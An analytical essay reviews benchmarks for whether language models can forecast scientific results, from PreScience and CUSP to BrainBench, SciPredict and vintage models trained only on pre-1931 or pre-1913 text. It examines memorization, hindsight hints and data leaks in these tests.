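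*PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for forecasting what scientists do, built from about 98,000 papers on AI posted between October 2023 and September 2025. Its seven tasks include forecasting who will write a paper together, which earlier work they will build on, how many citations a paper will receive, and which topics will grow. These can be hard to forecast, but scientists' simple habits explain part of the success. For example, one method listed an author's most frequent past co-authors, with as many names as there were co-authors on the author's next paper. It found 28 percent of those co-authors, while the best system found 34 percent.

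One PreScience task comes closer to the content of science. The model receives the titles and abstracts of the earlier papers that most influenced a future paper, and has to write the future paper's title and abstract. GPT-5 scores each attempt from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real title and abstract. It also scores its own attempts, but the models ranked similarly when other judges did the scoring. GPT-5's attempts averaged 5.64, or 5.86 when it could search the earlier literature. Submitting one of the influential papers, chosen at random, scored 4.31. With that score as the floor, GPT-5 without search covered (5.64 − 4.31)/(10 − 4.31), or about 23 percent, of the range up to 10.

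The list of influential papers is also a strong hint, since nobody has it before the authors choose their project. In one case the list included work on unanswerable questions and on how models represent truth. GPT-5 with search proposed a paper about finding a direction in a model's activations that marks a question as unanswerable, which was very close to the real paper and scored 9. It also correctly predicted the experimental result, that the method worked, but this was a safe guess because authors seldom write papers about methods that failed.

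*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 30,000 questions on citations, conference awards, professors' research directions and AI models' benchmark scores. Models answered from a frozen collection of earlier evidence, with no internet access. Using software tools to explore that collection raised their accuracy on the questions about professors from nearly zero to about two-thirds, because a model can match an anonymous paper to its author by reading the author's earlier work. The tools hardly helped with awards. On award questions from after the cutoff, the best of 11 models chose the correct award level from four options 33.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing.

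Only the questions about benchmark scores have measured results as answers. Models did very well on these, but they only had to place each score within a 20-point range, such as 60 to 80 percent. Someone who knew roughly how good recent models were could often do that without knowing anything about the specific model.

A vague forecast can also match more of what happens later than a precise one. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models the literature of a research community and asked for up to five ideas that the community would pursue next. Across 624 trials, the older Qwen2.5 models scored higher than GPT-4.1. The Qwen2.5 models also made broader forecasts, but Li and colleagues could not determine how much of the advantage came from that breadth.

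### CUSP and the question of whether something will be shown

CUSP, the largest test across the sciences, mixes the two kinds of forecast. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduced it as a set of 17,429 questions about 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026. Most of the events outside AI are papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. GPT-4o wrote the questions from the abstracts, and Grok-3 checked them.

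Some questions ask whether a paper will show a certain result by a certain date, and others ask when. Multiple-choice questions ask which of four approaches will solve a problem. In open questions, the model proposes its own approach, and another model scores the proposal out of 10. The table gives each model's scores on events after its cutoff.

| Model | Cutoff | Will it be shown? | Which approach? | Own proposal |
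|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 49.1% | 79.2% | 5.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 52.6% | 69.9% | 4.02 |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 48.0% | 58.9% | 4.18 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 51.9% | 53.0% | 3.26 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | June 2024 | 52.6% | 46.6% | 3.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | 45.3% | 43.4% | 3.49 |
| Random guessing | | 50% | 25% | |

Wu and colleagues conclude that models can often identify a plausible route to an advance but can't predict whether the advance will happen. The scores in the first column are weak evidence for the second claim. In one question, the model had to predict whether a study would show by December 2025 that a certain type of compound strengthens morphine's painkilling effect in mice without worsening its side effects. GPT-5.4 answered "no", explaining that such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by that date. The finding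 did appear, but the explanation was about the odds of publication, so we can learn little from the mistake about the model's knowledge of opioids.

The questions whose marked answer is "no" have a different fault, which is that this answer may be wrong. GPT-4o made each question by altering a real finding until the paper's abstract no longer supported it. One paper reported that, in certain catalysts, attraction between metal atoms outweighs the influence of the oxide underneath. The altered question asked whether a study would show this for particles smaller than two nanometres. CUSP counts "no" as correct because the abstract doesn't mention that size. When GPT-5.4 found the paper online, it answered "yes", which may be right.

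Search results suggest that such questions are common. In a sample of 500 events, unrestricted web access raised GPT-5.4's score on the choice of approach from 84 to 96 percent, as one would expect if it could find the papers. Its score on whether something would be shown rose only from 50 to 60 percent. If a model often gets a question wrong even when it can read the paper, the question does not mainly test foresight. The questions are still partly answerable, because people given the same background evidence as GPT-4o got 73 percent right on a set of AI-related events, compared with its 52.5 percent. But these people took part after many of the events had happened, and although they had to skip any event they recognized, they could have been influenced by things they half remembered.

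The questions about choice of approach are the more useful part of CUSP. Each one assumes that somebody solved the problem, so a model doesn't have to guess whether anyone will publish. GPT-5.4 was right more than three times as often as random guessing. Its accuracy was only about four percentage points lower for events after the cutoff than for earlier ones, so recall of particular papers probably explains little of its success. The rest could come from understanding the mechanisms or from a sense of which approaches are fashionable. The wording may also help, since GPT-4o took the correct option from a real abstract and invented the others. A tester could measure the effects of fashion and wording by showing a model the four options without the problem. If it still picked the right one far more than a quarter of the time, those effects would explain much of its success.

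Wrong choices are also hard to interpret. For the opioid problem, GPT-5.4 chose compounds that activate the receptor only weakly, while the real study used compounds that affect how the receptor releases a signalling molecule. The study's success with its approach did not show that weak activation would fail.

### BrainBench and its altered abstracts

An earlier benchmark, BrainBench, avoided questions about publication by presenting two versions of an already published study. For *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Luo, Rechardt and colleagues had neuroscientists change the results, but not the background or methods, of abstracts from the 2023 issues of the *Journal of Neuroscience*. For example, they might swap the roles of two brain regions or replace "increases" with "decreases". This produced 200 pairs of original and altered abstracts.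 The models tested are now several generations old, but the design and its checks are still instructive.

The models did not answer in words. Luo and colleagues calculated how surprising each version was to a model, using its perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{\text{average loss per token}}.$$

The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice. For example, if the average loss was 2.00 for the real abstract and 2.02 for the altered one, the perplexities were 7.39 and 7.54, and the choice was correct. The models averaged 81.4 percent correct. The 171 neuroscientists who took the same test averaged 63.4 percent, or 66.2 percent among those with the most expertise on each abstract.

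Luo and colleagues made several checks for memorization. One compares a passage's perplexity with how far an ordinary file-compression program can shrink it. If a passage is hard to compress but the model predicts it easily, the model has probably memorized it. The Gettysburg Address looked memorized by this measure, and the BrainBench abstracts did not. However, the measure barely distinguished scientific articles known to be in some models' training data from articles known not to be. It can therefore detect a famous speech copied thousands of times, but it would probably miss an abstract that appeared only once in the training data.

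In another check, the models scored no higher on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, although the early ones were more likely to have been available as preprints before training ended. The most convincing check used a small model trained from scratch on published neuroscience articles, excluding preprints and every abstract in the test. This model also outperformed the human experts.

Models that have not memorized the results could still be relying on association. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences with the results, so they must have used the rest of the abstract rather than just picking out altered sentences that sounded odd. But scientists write the rest of an abstract after they know the result. They choose background that leads up to it, and often end with a conclusion that fits it. A reader can sometimes guess the result from how the abstract is written,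 without knowing how the brain works. In the Dunmarrow example, an article that opens by describing the terrible state of the mountain roads is unlikely to report that salt was cheap there.

Other results also fit an explanation based on patterns of text. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones. Items that were hard for one model tended to be hard for the others (an average correlation of 0.75), but difficulty for models correlated only weakly with difficulty for people (0.15). *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text with its order reversed also did very well on BrainBench. None of this is decisive, since reversed text contains the same facts and a model could use real knowledge of the brain in a way that people don't. Luo and colleagues describe the task as combining many noisy signals from across the field, rather than as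 deduction. That ability is closer to knowing the usual results of neuroscience than to having a model of a brain circuit.

A tester can keep hindsight out of the wording by using a description written before the experiment, such as a clinical trial's registered plan.

### Experiments in physics, chemistry and biology

Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict experimental results directly in *SciPredict*. Specialists drew 405 tasks from papers published after 31 March 2025, describing each experiment's set-up and measurements but not its outcome. About 40 percent of the tasks are multiple-choice, 32 percent require a written explanation and 28 percent require a number within an accepted range. The models could not search the web.

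The 15 models scored between 14 and 26 percent, and human specialists answering questions in their own subfields scored about 20 percent. The lowest model scores are close to what guessing would produce. The multiple-choice questions have three or four options, so someone who guessed on those and got everything else wrong would score between 10 and 13 percent overall. The stronger models did better than that on the kind of question that a test of the subject matter should contain.

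Recall is unlikely to explain such low scores, though it remains possible. Sehwag and colleagues treat every task as later than the models' training data, but Ye and colleagues give the cutoff for one of those models, GPT-5.2, as 31 August 2025, five months after the earliest papers could have appeared.

Accuracy varied with the type of question, and this variation is more informative than the averages. The specialists rated how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. They were right about 5 percent of the time when they thought this impossible and about 80 percent of the time when they thought it very feasible. The models also rated feasibility, but they were right about 20 percent of the time whatever rating they gave. They did better, however, on the questions that the specialists had rated as feasible. Apparently the models could work out some results that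 follow from known principles, but could not tell which results those were.

Sehwag and colleagues also added relevant background facts, chosen by specialists, to the prompt, which raised accuracy by about 3 points on average. When tested on these facts separately, the models got more than 70 percent right. Most still made better predictions when the prompt included the facts they had got right than when it gave only the ones they had missed. When the models wrote their own background notes, accuracy usually fell. The models may not have connected facts they could recall to the experiment. Alternatively, the specialists' choice of facts may itself have been a hint, since they had read the paper and knew which facts would matter. Having specialists who had not seen the results choose the facts would separate these explanations.

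Newer models have since superseded the ones in this study, which included Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so the scores describe the models of early 2026, not current ones.

### Which AI method will win

AI experiments suit such tests because researchers publish many of them and report most results as scores. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions of two methods with the same goal, such as two ways of bypassing a chatbot's safety training, and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one method published after GPT-4.1's training cutoff.

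GPT-4.1 was right 51.4 percent of the time before any special training. Wen and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and marked inconsistent answers as wrong, so a model that guessed independently each time would score only 25 percent. They call GPT-4.1's score no better than random guessing, but a score near 50 could come from a steady preference for some irrelevant feature, or from some real knowledge combined with a tendency to favour whichever method came first.

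GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 6,000 older pairs and given a tool that retrieved earlier papers, reached 77 percent. On a harder set of 45 pairs about language processing, the system was right on 29, while the majority vote of five specialists was right on 22. GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on the same pairs, reached 53.7 percent, so the training examples did not contain a shortcut that any model could learn.

The system might still have learned what winning methods usually look like. Wen and colleagues tested this more thoroughly than most. They added the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing methods, which barely affected the results. They also had a language model propose hundreds of superficial differences between the methods the system favoured and the ones it rejected. Across the 289 usable differences, accuracy averaged 81.3 percent on pairs where the feature pointed to the winner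 and 68.5 percent on pairs where it pointed to the loser. A system that relied entirely on one such feature would have got nearly all of the second group wrong. These cues seem to account for part of the score, though combinations of them could account for more.

They also tested the system on 33 pairs from research that had never been published, so the answers could not have leaked from the literature. It got 21 right, or 63.6 percent. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because random guessing would do at least as well about one time in 12. Each pair compared a newly invented method with an established one, so it would also be useful to compare the system with a rule that always picks the established method.

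*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) used a larger set of 11,488 pairs from 724 public rankings, and found that models with only 8 billion parameters could beat frontier models after fine-tuning. Frontier models know far more about AI, so the small models probably gained something specific to the task. They may have learned which kinds of method tend to win across the field. To test for more than that, a tester could ask on which benchmark the winning method will lose, or how removing one component will change the result, since knowing what usually wins helps little with either question.

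### Trials with people

Regularities of this kind are a particular problem in social science. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used a system to forecast the results of 276 field experiments from well-known economics papers. The system was right 78 percent of the time, but it did worse on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

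Because the papers were well known, a model could have read about many of the results, so a tester would need to separately score the experiments published after the model's training cutoff. Even then, 78 percent is hard to interpret without a baseline. Researchers usually test a measure because they expect it to work, and journals tend to prefer studies that found an effect. If 75 of 100 published trials found the hoped-for effect, always predicting success would be right 75 percent of the time. The informative trials are the other 25, where the measure did nothing or backfired. Accuracy might have dropped on socially complicated subjects because the usual assumptions fail more often there.

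Researchers also use language models to simulate the people in a trial. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) warns that the simulation can look convincing without being informative about the trial's outcome. Suppose a model simulates 1,000 households in Dunmarrow, and their spending on salt has the same average and spread as that of real households. This match doesn't show that the model can predict how much less salt they would buy if the council added a toll. The treatment effect is the difference between purchases with and without the toll, and a model can match one of these well while getting the difference wrong. The tester should therefore score the forecast of the difference.

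### Solutions to open problems

In mathematics, a model can be tested on questions that nobody had answered when it was trained. An example from October 2026 concerns a problem called 3-SAT. Suppose that Dunmarrow's council has to accept or reject each of *n* proposals. Every resident names three wishes, such as "build the bridge" or "don't raise the toll", and is satisfied if the council grants at least one of them. The problem is to determine whether the council can satisfy every resident.

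With 30 proposals there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible sets of decisions, and each additional proposal doubles that number. Faster methods than trying every set had long existed, but in the worst case each additional proposal still multiplied their running time by a fixed factor. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no method could avoid this. More exactly, the hypothesis implies that if the worst-case running time for *n* proposals is 2^*f*(*n*), then *f*(*n*)/*n* cannot approach zero as *n* grows.

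Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis by giving a method for which

$$\frac{f(n)}{n} \to 0 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty.$$

The method also counts how many sets of decisions would satisfy everybody, which is a harder problem. According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens with no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The proof is also in a form that Lean, a proof-checking program, can verify step by step. A model at OpenAI independently reached a similar result around the same time.

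The Claude model cannot have recalled this algorithm, because nobody had found one. Association doesn't explain the answer either, because researchers had spent years proving that other problems were hard if the hypothesis was true, so the literature usually linked 3-SAT to the absence of such an algorithm. If test questions are graded by what could explain a correct answer, this one is about as remote from recall and association as a question can be.

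Luck could explain a correct yes-or-no answer, but not a long proof in which every step is valid. Persistence is a more serious alternative explanation. Fourteen million tokens is roughly the length of a hundred long books, and a model that can check its own work may try many ideas before one succeeds. Anthropic reports that an unreleased Claude model working on the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, tried 650 ideas without success. After further prompting, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself and found a new bound. Blind search could not do this, because there are far too many possible arguments and a checker only rejects bad ones. The model has to propose steps that have a reasonable chance of contributing to a proof. But the success also depended on tools and many attempts, so it doesn't imply that the model would solve a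 similar problem on the first try.

The 3-SAT proof is therefore strong evidence of structured competence in one part of mathematics. To find it, the model had to keep track of defined objects, work out how they constrain one another, and derive a consequence that no text contained. One proof shows that a model can do this but not how often it succeeds, since developers announce their successes and rarely list the problems on which their models failed. To measure a success rate, a tester would have to choose a set of open problems in advance and report every result. The proof also does not show that the same model could place a new town on a road network.

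The algorithm also follows from the definitions of 3-SAT and of a computation, so it isn't an empirical prediction that an observation could refute. A mathematician can prove what orbits look like under an inverse-cube law as easily as under the real one, and neither proof shows which law governs the planets. Anyone can derive a price of 150 crowns from a quay price of 60 and a carriage cost of 90, but only the ledger can show whether people in Dunmarrow paid it. A proof tests whether a model can work out consequences, but not whether it starts with the right facts and laws.

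Even a forecast about real computers would not follow from the theorem. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or clauses, far more than any computer could store. An empirical question about 3-SAT would be how long a particular program will take on a particular set of formulas next week, because somebody could run the program and find that the model's forecast was wrong.

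## Training a model only on text from before a discovery

A vintage model is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date. It would give a tester more control than a commercial model, whose developer chose the cutoff and whose training text she can't search for hints. Owain Evans suggests several uses in his talk *Vintage Large Language Models*. A model with a 2019 cutoff could forecast the course of the COVID-19 pandemic as reports came in. One with a 1989 cutoff could try to reinvent the web or quantum computing, and one with a 1600 cutoff could try to discover Newton's laws.

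In the best-known proposal, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggests training a model on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it finds general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Researchers call this the Einstein test. If the training data contains no later text, the theory is both temporally novel and use-novel for the model. The theory may still resemble things the model has read, because Einstein and others published parts of it earlier.

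Telling a current model to pretend that the year is 1911 doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, though it would be much cheaper than training a new model. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that knowledge bearing on the question only indirectly is especially hard to remove this way. Disguising the problem is also unreliable. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), an open model with 20 billion parameters was given three historical cases and two invented ones, and had to say which of two rival explanations reinterpreted existing theory. It was right in 87 percent of trials with the original names and 48 percent with the names replaced, so it was apparently relying on recall. But in the case of Einstein against Hendrik Lorentz, it was right all 12 times even with the names replaced. It may have judged the case correctly or recognized it from its structure, and a tester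 can't tell which.

### Talkie and its modern twin

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one of the largest vintage models so far. The model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. For comparison, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained a "modern twin" on text from the web, using the same architecture and the same amount of computation.

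Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and numeracy but worse on knowledge. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested both models on talkie's own period, with questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. It counted the answer to which each model gave the highest probability as that model's choice. On knowledge and inference, talkie was right 44.0 percent of the time and the twin 34.1 percent. So a vintage model's low score on a modern exam partly reflects its unfamiliarity with the modern world. When the models had to write their own answers to the period questions, however, commercial models did much better than vintage ones.

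Levine and colleagues also tested whether vintage models could learn Python, a programming language from the 1990s, using a few examples in the prompt. A model passed a problem if at least one of 100 attempts was correct. The vintage models did far worse than their modern counterparts but improved slowly with size. All their correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example. In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. Talkie copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus.

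Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It is weak evidence, because "encode" and "decode" are opposites in ordinary writing, as are plus and minus. The 100 attempts also make luck more likely. If a model has probability *p* of making the right change on each independent attempt, it passes with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^{100},$$

which is 63 percent even if *p* is only 1 percent.

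A better problem would use a cipher that the obvious opposite operation doesn't decode. Suppose the letters are numbered from 0 to 25, and the encoder multiplies each number by 3 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 26. Letter 10 becomes 30, which leaves 4. Dividing 4 by 3 doesn't recover the letter. The decoder has to multiply by 9, because 3 × 9 is one more than 26, and 4 × 9 = 36, which leaves 10. To find this, a model would need to know more than that division is the opposite of multiplication.

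### What a rise in surprise measures

To study foresight more broadly, Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and measured how surprising talkie found each one. They used bits per byte, because models divide text into tokens differently and their losses per token are therefore hard to compare. An ordinary English letter or space takes one byte, and

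$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{total loss}}{\ln 2 \times \text{number of bytes}}.$$

If the total loss on an 80-byte sentence is 67, the result is 67/(0.693 × 80), or about 1.2 bits per byte. A lower figure means the sentence was more predictable to the model.

Talkie's surprise increased for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The increase could reflect a failure to predict the events, but it could also reflect the new words, names and topics that later events involve. For example, "Hackers shut down the hospital's computers" would surprise a model from 1930 even if it predicted that criminals would attack hospitals.

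Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, provide data that help separate these explanations. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on English text dated 1700 to 1913. They then measured the surprise of several models at 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, and separately asked the vintage models about events. The table counts an event as recalled if the model gave the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question.

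| Model (chat version, if there is one) | Cutoff | Bits per byte before cutoff | Bits per byte after cutoff | Ratio | Earlier events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 1.320 | 1.870 | 1.42 | 34.5% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.227 | 1.616 | 1.32 | 6.2% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.541 | 2.186 | 1.42 | 5.6% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.671 | 2.254 | 1.35 | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 | 0.0% |
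| Llama 3.1 8B (modern) | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 | not tested |

The base versions of talkie, TypewriterLM and GPT-1900, which had no chat training, have ratios of 1.41, 1.30 and 1.40.

Llama's ratio seems to be evidence against the vocabulary explanation, because English changed little in the two years after Llama's training cutoff. However, the ratio depends on only 38 events from after the cutoff. Llama's training data also probably included Wikipedia's descriptions of the earlier events, which would make its figure for those events unusually low.

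The weakest models, Mr. Chatterbox and TimeCapsuleLLM, recalled almost no events from before the cutoff, so they had little knowledge of events to lose after it. Their surprise still rose by 35 and 19 percent. GPT-1900's surprise rose as much as talkie's, although talkie recalled six times as large a share of earlier events. New words, names and topics therefore probably account for much of the rise. Some of it could still reflect knowledge of events, since knowledge that is too weak for a model to answer a question about an event can still lower its surprise at a description of that event.

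Another experiment by Luo and colleagues shows how much wording affects a model's accuracy. They took multiple-choice questions about how everyday scenes continue, kept those on timeless subjects such as cooking and fishing, and had a modern model rewrite them in the prose style of around 1800. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2 to 40.0 percent, while the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2 to 54.0 percent.

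A tester could reduce the effect of vocabulary by comparing two versions of the same event, as BrainBench does. "Britain grants India independence in 1947" and "Britain refuses India independence in 1947" both use words that were common in 1930. It would be evidence of foresight if the model assigned a higher probability to the true version in far more than half of such pairs and no leak explained the result.

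### GPT-1900 and the examiner's help

Michael Hla used a smaller vintage model, GPT-1900, to look for discoveries in physics. Hla's notes on one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, list four stages of training. The model, which has 3.29 billion parameters, learned from 22 billion tokens of old text, then from physics texts, and then from examples of the kind of answer wanted. Finally, Hla used reinforcement learning on "contradictions", experimental results that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, and the model had to reason about why the old physics failed. The results concerned the photoelectric effect (light freeing electrons from metal), the radiation from hot bodies, and radioactive decay.

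This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and a later one did better. The notes don't include a score from before the reinforcement learning, so it is hard to tell how much that training helped. Hla also chose the training step with the highest evaluation score, so 0.58 is probably higher than the model would score on new problems.

A more serious problem is that the people who write the prompts already know the answers. In 1900 nobody knew which results would overturn classical physics. The table shows how much four possible prompts about light would reveal about the answer.

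| Prompt | What the examiner has supplied |
|---|---|
| What is light? | Only the subject |
| Here are 40 recent results in optics. Which conflict with the wave theory? | That there is a conflict |
| Brighter light frees more electrons from a metal, but not faster ones. Why? | Which result matters, and which feature of it |
| Could light arrive in separate packets of energy? | The answer |

A correct answer to the last prompt would be almost no evidence, since a model that tends to agree would give it, but a wrong answer can still be informative. Robin Sloan asked talkie whether electric circuits might correspond to George Boole's logic, an idea that later became fundamental to computer design. Talkie answered no, although the question contained the idea. Sloan notes that the test was not entirely fair, because talkie had no training in reasoning at length.

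Rewards can also supply the answer. Suppose that GPT-1900 at first proposes that light comes in packets in one answer out of 1,000, and a judge who knows modern physics rewards that answer. After enough rounds of reinforcement learning, the model might propose packets half the time. The model produced the idea, but the judge picked it out from 999 other answers. By the definition that Pizzochero and Ratti start from, the final answer is an accommodation even though no text in the corpus contained it, because training selected the model to give it.

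To avoid this, a developer could reward the model only for resolving puzzles that scientists had settled by 1900, such as the irregular orbit of Uranus that led to Neptune, and keep the later ones for the test. The test should also ask for consequences that neither the prompt nor the rewards mention. Einstein's explanation of the photoelectric effect in 1905 was that light of frequency *f* comes in packets of energy *hf*, where *h* is a constant. If an electron needs energy *W* to escape from the metal, its greatest possible energy afterwards is

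$$E = hf - W.$$

Suppose *W* is 2 units and light of some colour frees electrons with up to 1 unit of energy. Each packet carries 3 units. At twice the frequency, a packet carries 6 units, so the electrons leave with up to 4. A model that has only learned to talk about packets might double the electrons' original energy and answer 2.

Asking for numbers also keeps the examiner from reading too much into fluent prose. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026), a model trained on Classical Chinese explained the internet in terms of Qing dynasty manufacturing quotas and Bitcoin in terms of ritual jade. Its answers were grammatical but completely wrong. A sympathetic reader could probably still interpret the Bitcoin answer as hinting at decentralized exchange.

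### Leaks in historical text

A vintage model's predictions are novel only if its corpus contains nothing written after the cutoff. An earlier version of talkie, with 7 billion parameters, had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal legislation, both of which came after 1930. The larger version also learned some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had used a classifier to remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. Sources of such leaks include modern introductions and footnotes in old books, and wrong dates in library catalogues.

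Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to their sources. The model learned that Czechoslovakia was founded in 1918, apparently from a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*. An earlier version learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from the *Journal of the House of Representatives*. The catalogue had dated each volume by the year its series began, which was 1882 for *Mineral Resources* and 1789 for the *Journal*.

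The same mistake could ruin an Einstein test, in which the training corpus is meant to end in 1911. Arthur Eddington and his colleagues published their measurements of starlight bending near the Sun in 1920, in the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society*. If a catalogue dated that volume to 1665, when the journal began, the corpus would include the best early evidence for general relativity.

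Some data from after 1900 also leaked into the standard GPT-1900 base model, as Hla notes in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. Hla made a separate series of models without that data. Luo and colleagues measured the standard model's surprise and still found a ratio of 1.40, so a clear rise in surprise at the cutoff doesn't rule out leaks.

Asking the model about later events is a more direct check, but the results depend on how much it can recall. By a looser standard that doesn't require the right year, talkie showed some knowledge of 53.3 percent of the earlier events and 0.9 percent of the later ones. If leaked events are as easy to recall as earlier ones, then about 0.9/53.3, or 1.7 percent, of the later events had leaked. TypewriterLM's figures were 20.3 and 0.6 percent, which by the same calculation gives 3.0 percent. Its raw rate may be lower than talkie's only because it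 recalled less. These rough estimates would be too high if some correct answers were lucky guesses, and too low if leaked events appear in fewer documents and are harder to recall. For a test of relativity, the overall rate matters less than whether the corpus contains anything about relativity.

Post-training can reintroduce modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues fine-tuned talkie on etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias from the period, but they also used Claude models to judge its answers and hold conversations with it. Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM. Its example answers came from old documents and could use only words from the source passage and a short list of function words such as "the", though a modern model still wrote some of the questions.

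Evans describes a leak that filtering can't remove, a "shadow of the future" on old data. People preserve what later turns out to matter. If librarians scanned the physics journals that led to relativity before those that didn't, the corpus would be skewed towards relativity even if every document predated the theory.

### Too little text, badly transcribed

Text from 1930 or earlier has to come from scans of paper, and the software that reads the scans makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computation, models trained on machine transcriptions of old texts reached only 30 percent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Newer systems read old pages more accurately but sometimes insert modern facts, which is another way for later knowledge to leak into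 the training data.

Old text is also much scarcer than modern text. TypewriterLM trained on a corpus of 54 billion tokens, going through it about two and a half times. Ranke-4B, a family of vintage models that economic historians built with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, trained on 80 billion tokens. Evans estimates that a leading model might need 50 trillion words.

Vintage models are therefore weak for their size. On the easier part of a school science test, talkie got 55.8 percent right. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about an eighth as many parameters, got 50.8 percent, and Qwen3-4B got 77.4 percent. If talkie failed to derive general relativity, we would learn almost nothing about whether language models can make discoveries, because a model that struggles with school science would fail anyway.

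Comparing talkie with its modern twin can help explain why talkie fails a test, but not a test on relativity, because the twin has read about it. A tester could instead ask both models to discover an invented law from simulated experiments described in words that were common in 1930. If both failed, the likely cause would be their size or training method, but if only talkie failed, its old corpus would be a better explanation.

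### Whether a language model could make Einstein's jump

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that current language models are good at induction (finding patterns in many cases) and increasingly good at deduction (deriving consequences from rules). He expects them to fail the Einstein test because he thinks they lack the kind of abduction (inventing an explanation) that gave Einstein his starting assumptions.

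Part of his argument is that Einstein had almost no prediction errors to correct. Experiments had shown that the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity pulls on, to about one part in a billion. Newton's theory explained everything that astronomers saw except a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which they attributed to a hypothetical planet called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have gained little by rebuilding physics, and might well have explained the shift with an extra planet, as the astronomers did.

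According to Zahavy, Einstein found the equivalence principle by imagining physical experiences. A man falling from a roof would feel no gravity, and a physicist in a box accelerating through space would see objects fall just as they do on Earth. Zahavy argues that a model trained on text has no such experience to simulate. He suggests it would need a simulator it can act in, such as Google DeepMind's Genie.

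He concedes that an AI system could plausibly notice from the scientific literature that Newton's physics conflicts with the theory of electromagnetism, and that a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of general relativity. Both concessions weaken the argument about errors. A model doesn't need an error in its predictions of planets to find the conflict, and a trained model asked to reconcile the two theories could answer without another round of error reduction.

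The argument then depends on whether the new assumptions require imagined physical experience. Zahavy's main evidence is Einstein's account of his own thinking, which shows how one person found the principle, but not that this is the only way to find it. Many books describe what it is like to fall or to ride in a lift, and nobody knows whether a model could find the principle from those descriptions. Zahavy also cites the planetary-orbit experiment by Vafa and colleagues, but the network in that experiment was not trained on any physics texts. The 3-SAT algorithm does not refute his argument, though, because it follows from definitions that the model already had.

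An Einstein test could provide better evidence, but it would need an earlier cutoff than Hassabis's 1911. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907 and used it in 1911 to predict that the Sun bends starlight. A model trained on both papers would already have the principle, which Zahavy thinks it couldn't invent, so the test would mainly cover the derivation, which he thinks it could manage. A test of his claim should use a corpus that ends before 1907 and check whether the model proposes the principle itself. Both papers were in German, so an English-only corpus might omit them even with a 1911 cutoff.

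### The case for larger vintage models

Larger vintage models would make failures easier to interpret. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues planned to release one that summer that would be comparable to GPT-3, a model from 2020. They estimated they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Even the planned models would be far weaker than current ones. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still listed the 13-billion-parameter talkie as one of the largest vintage models.

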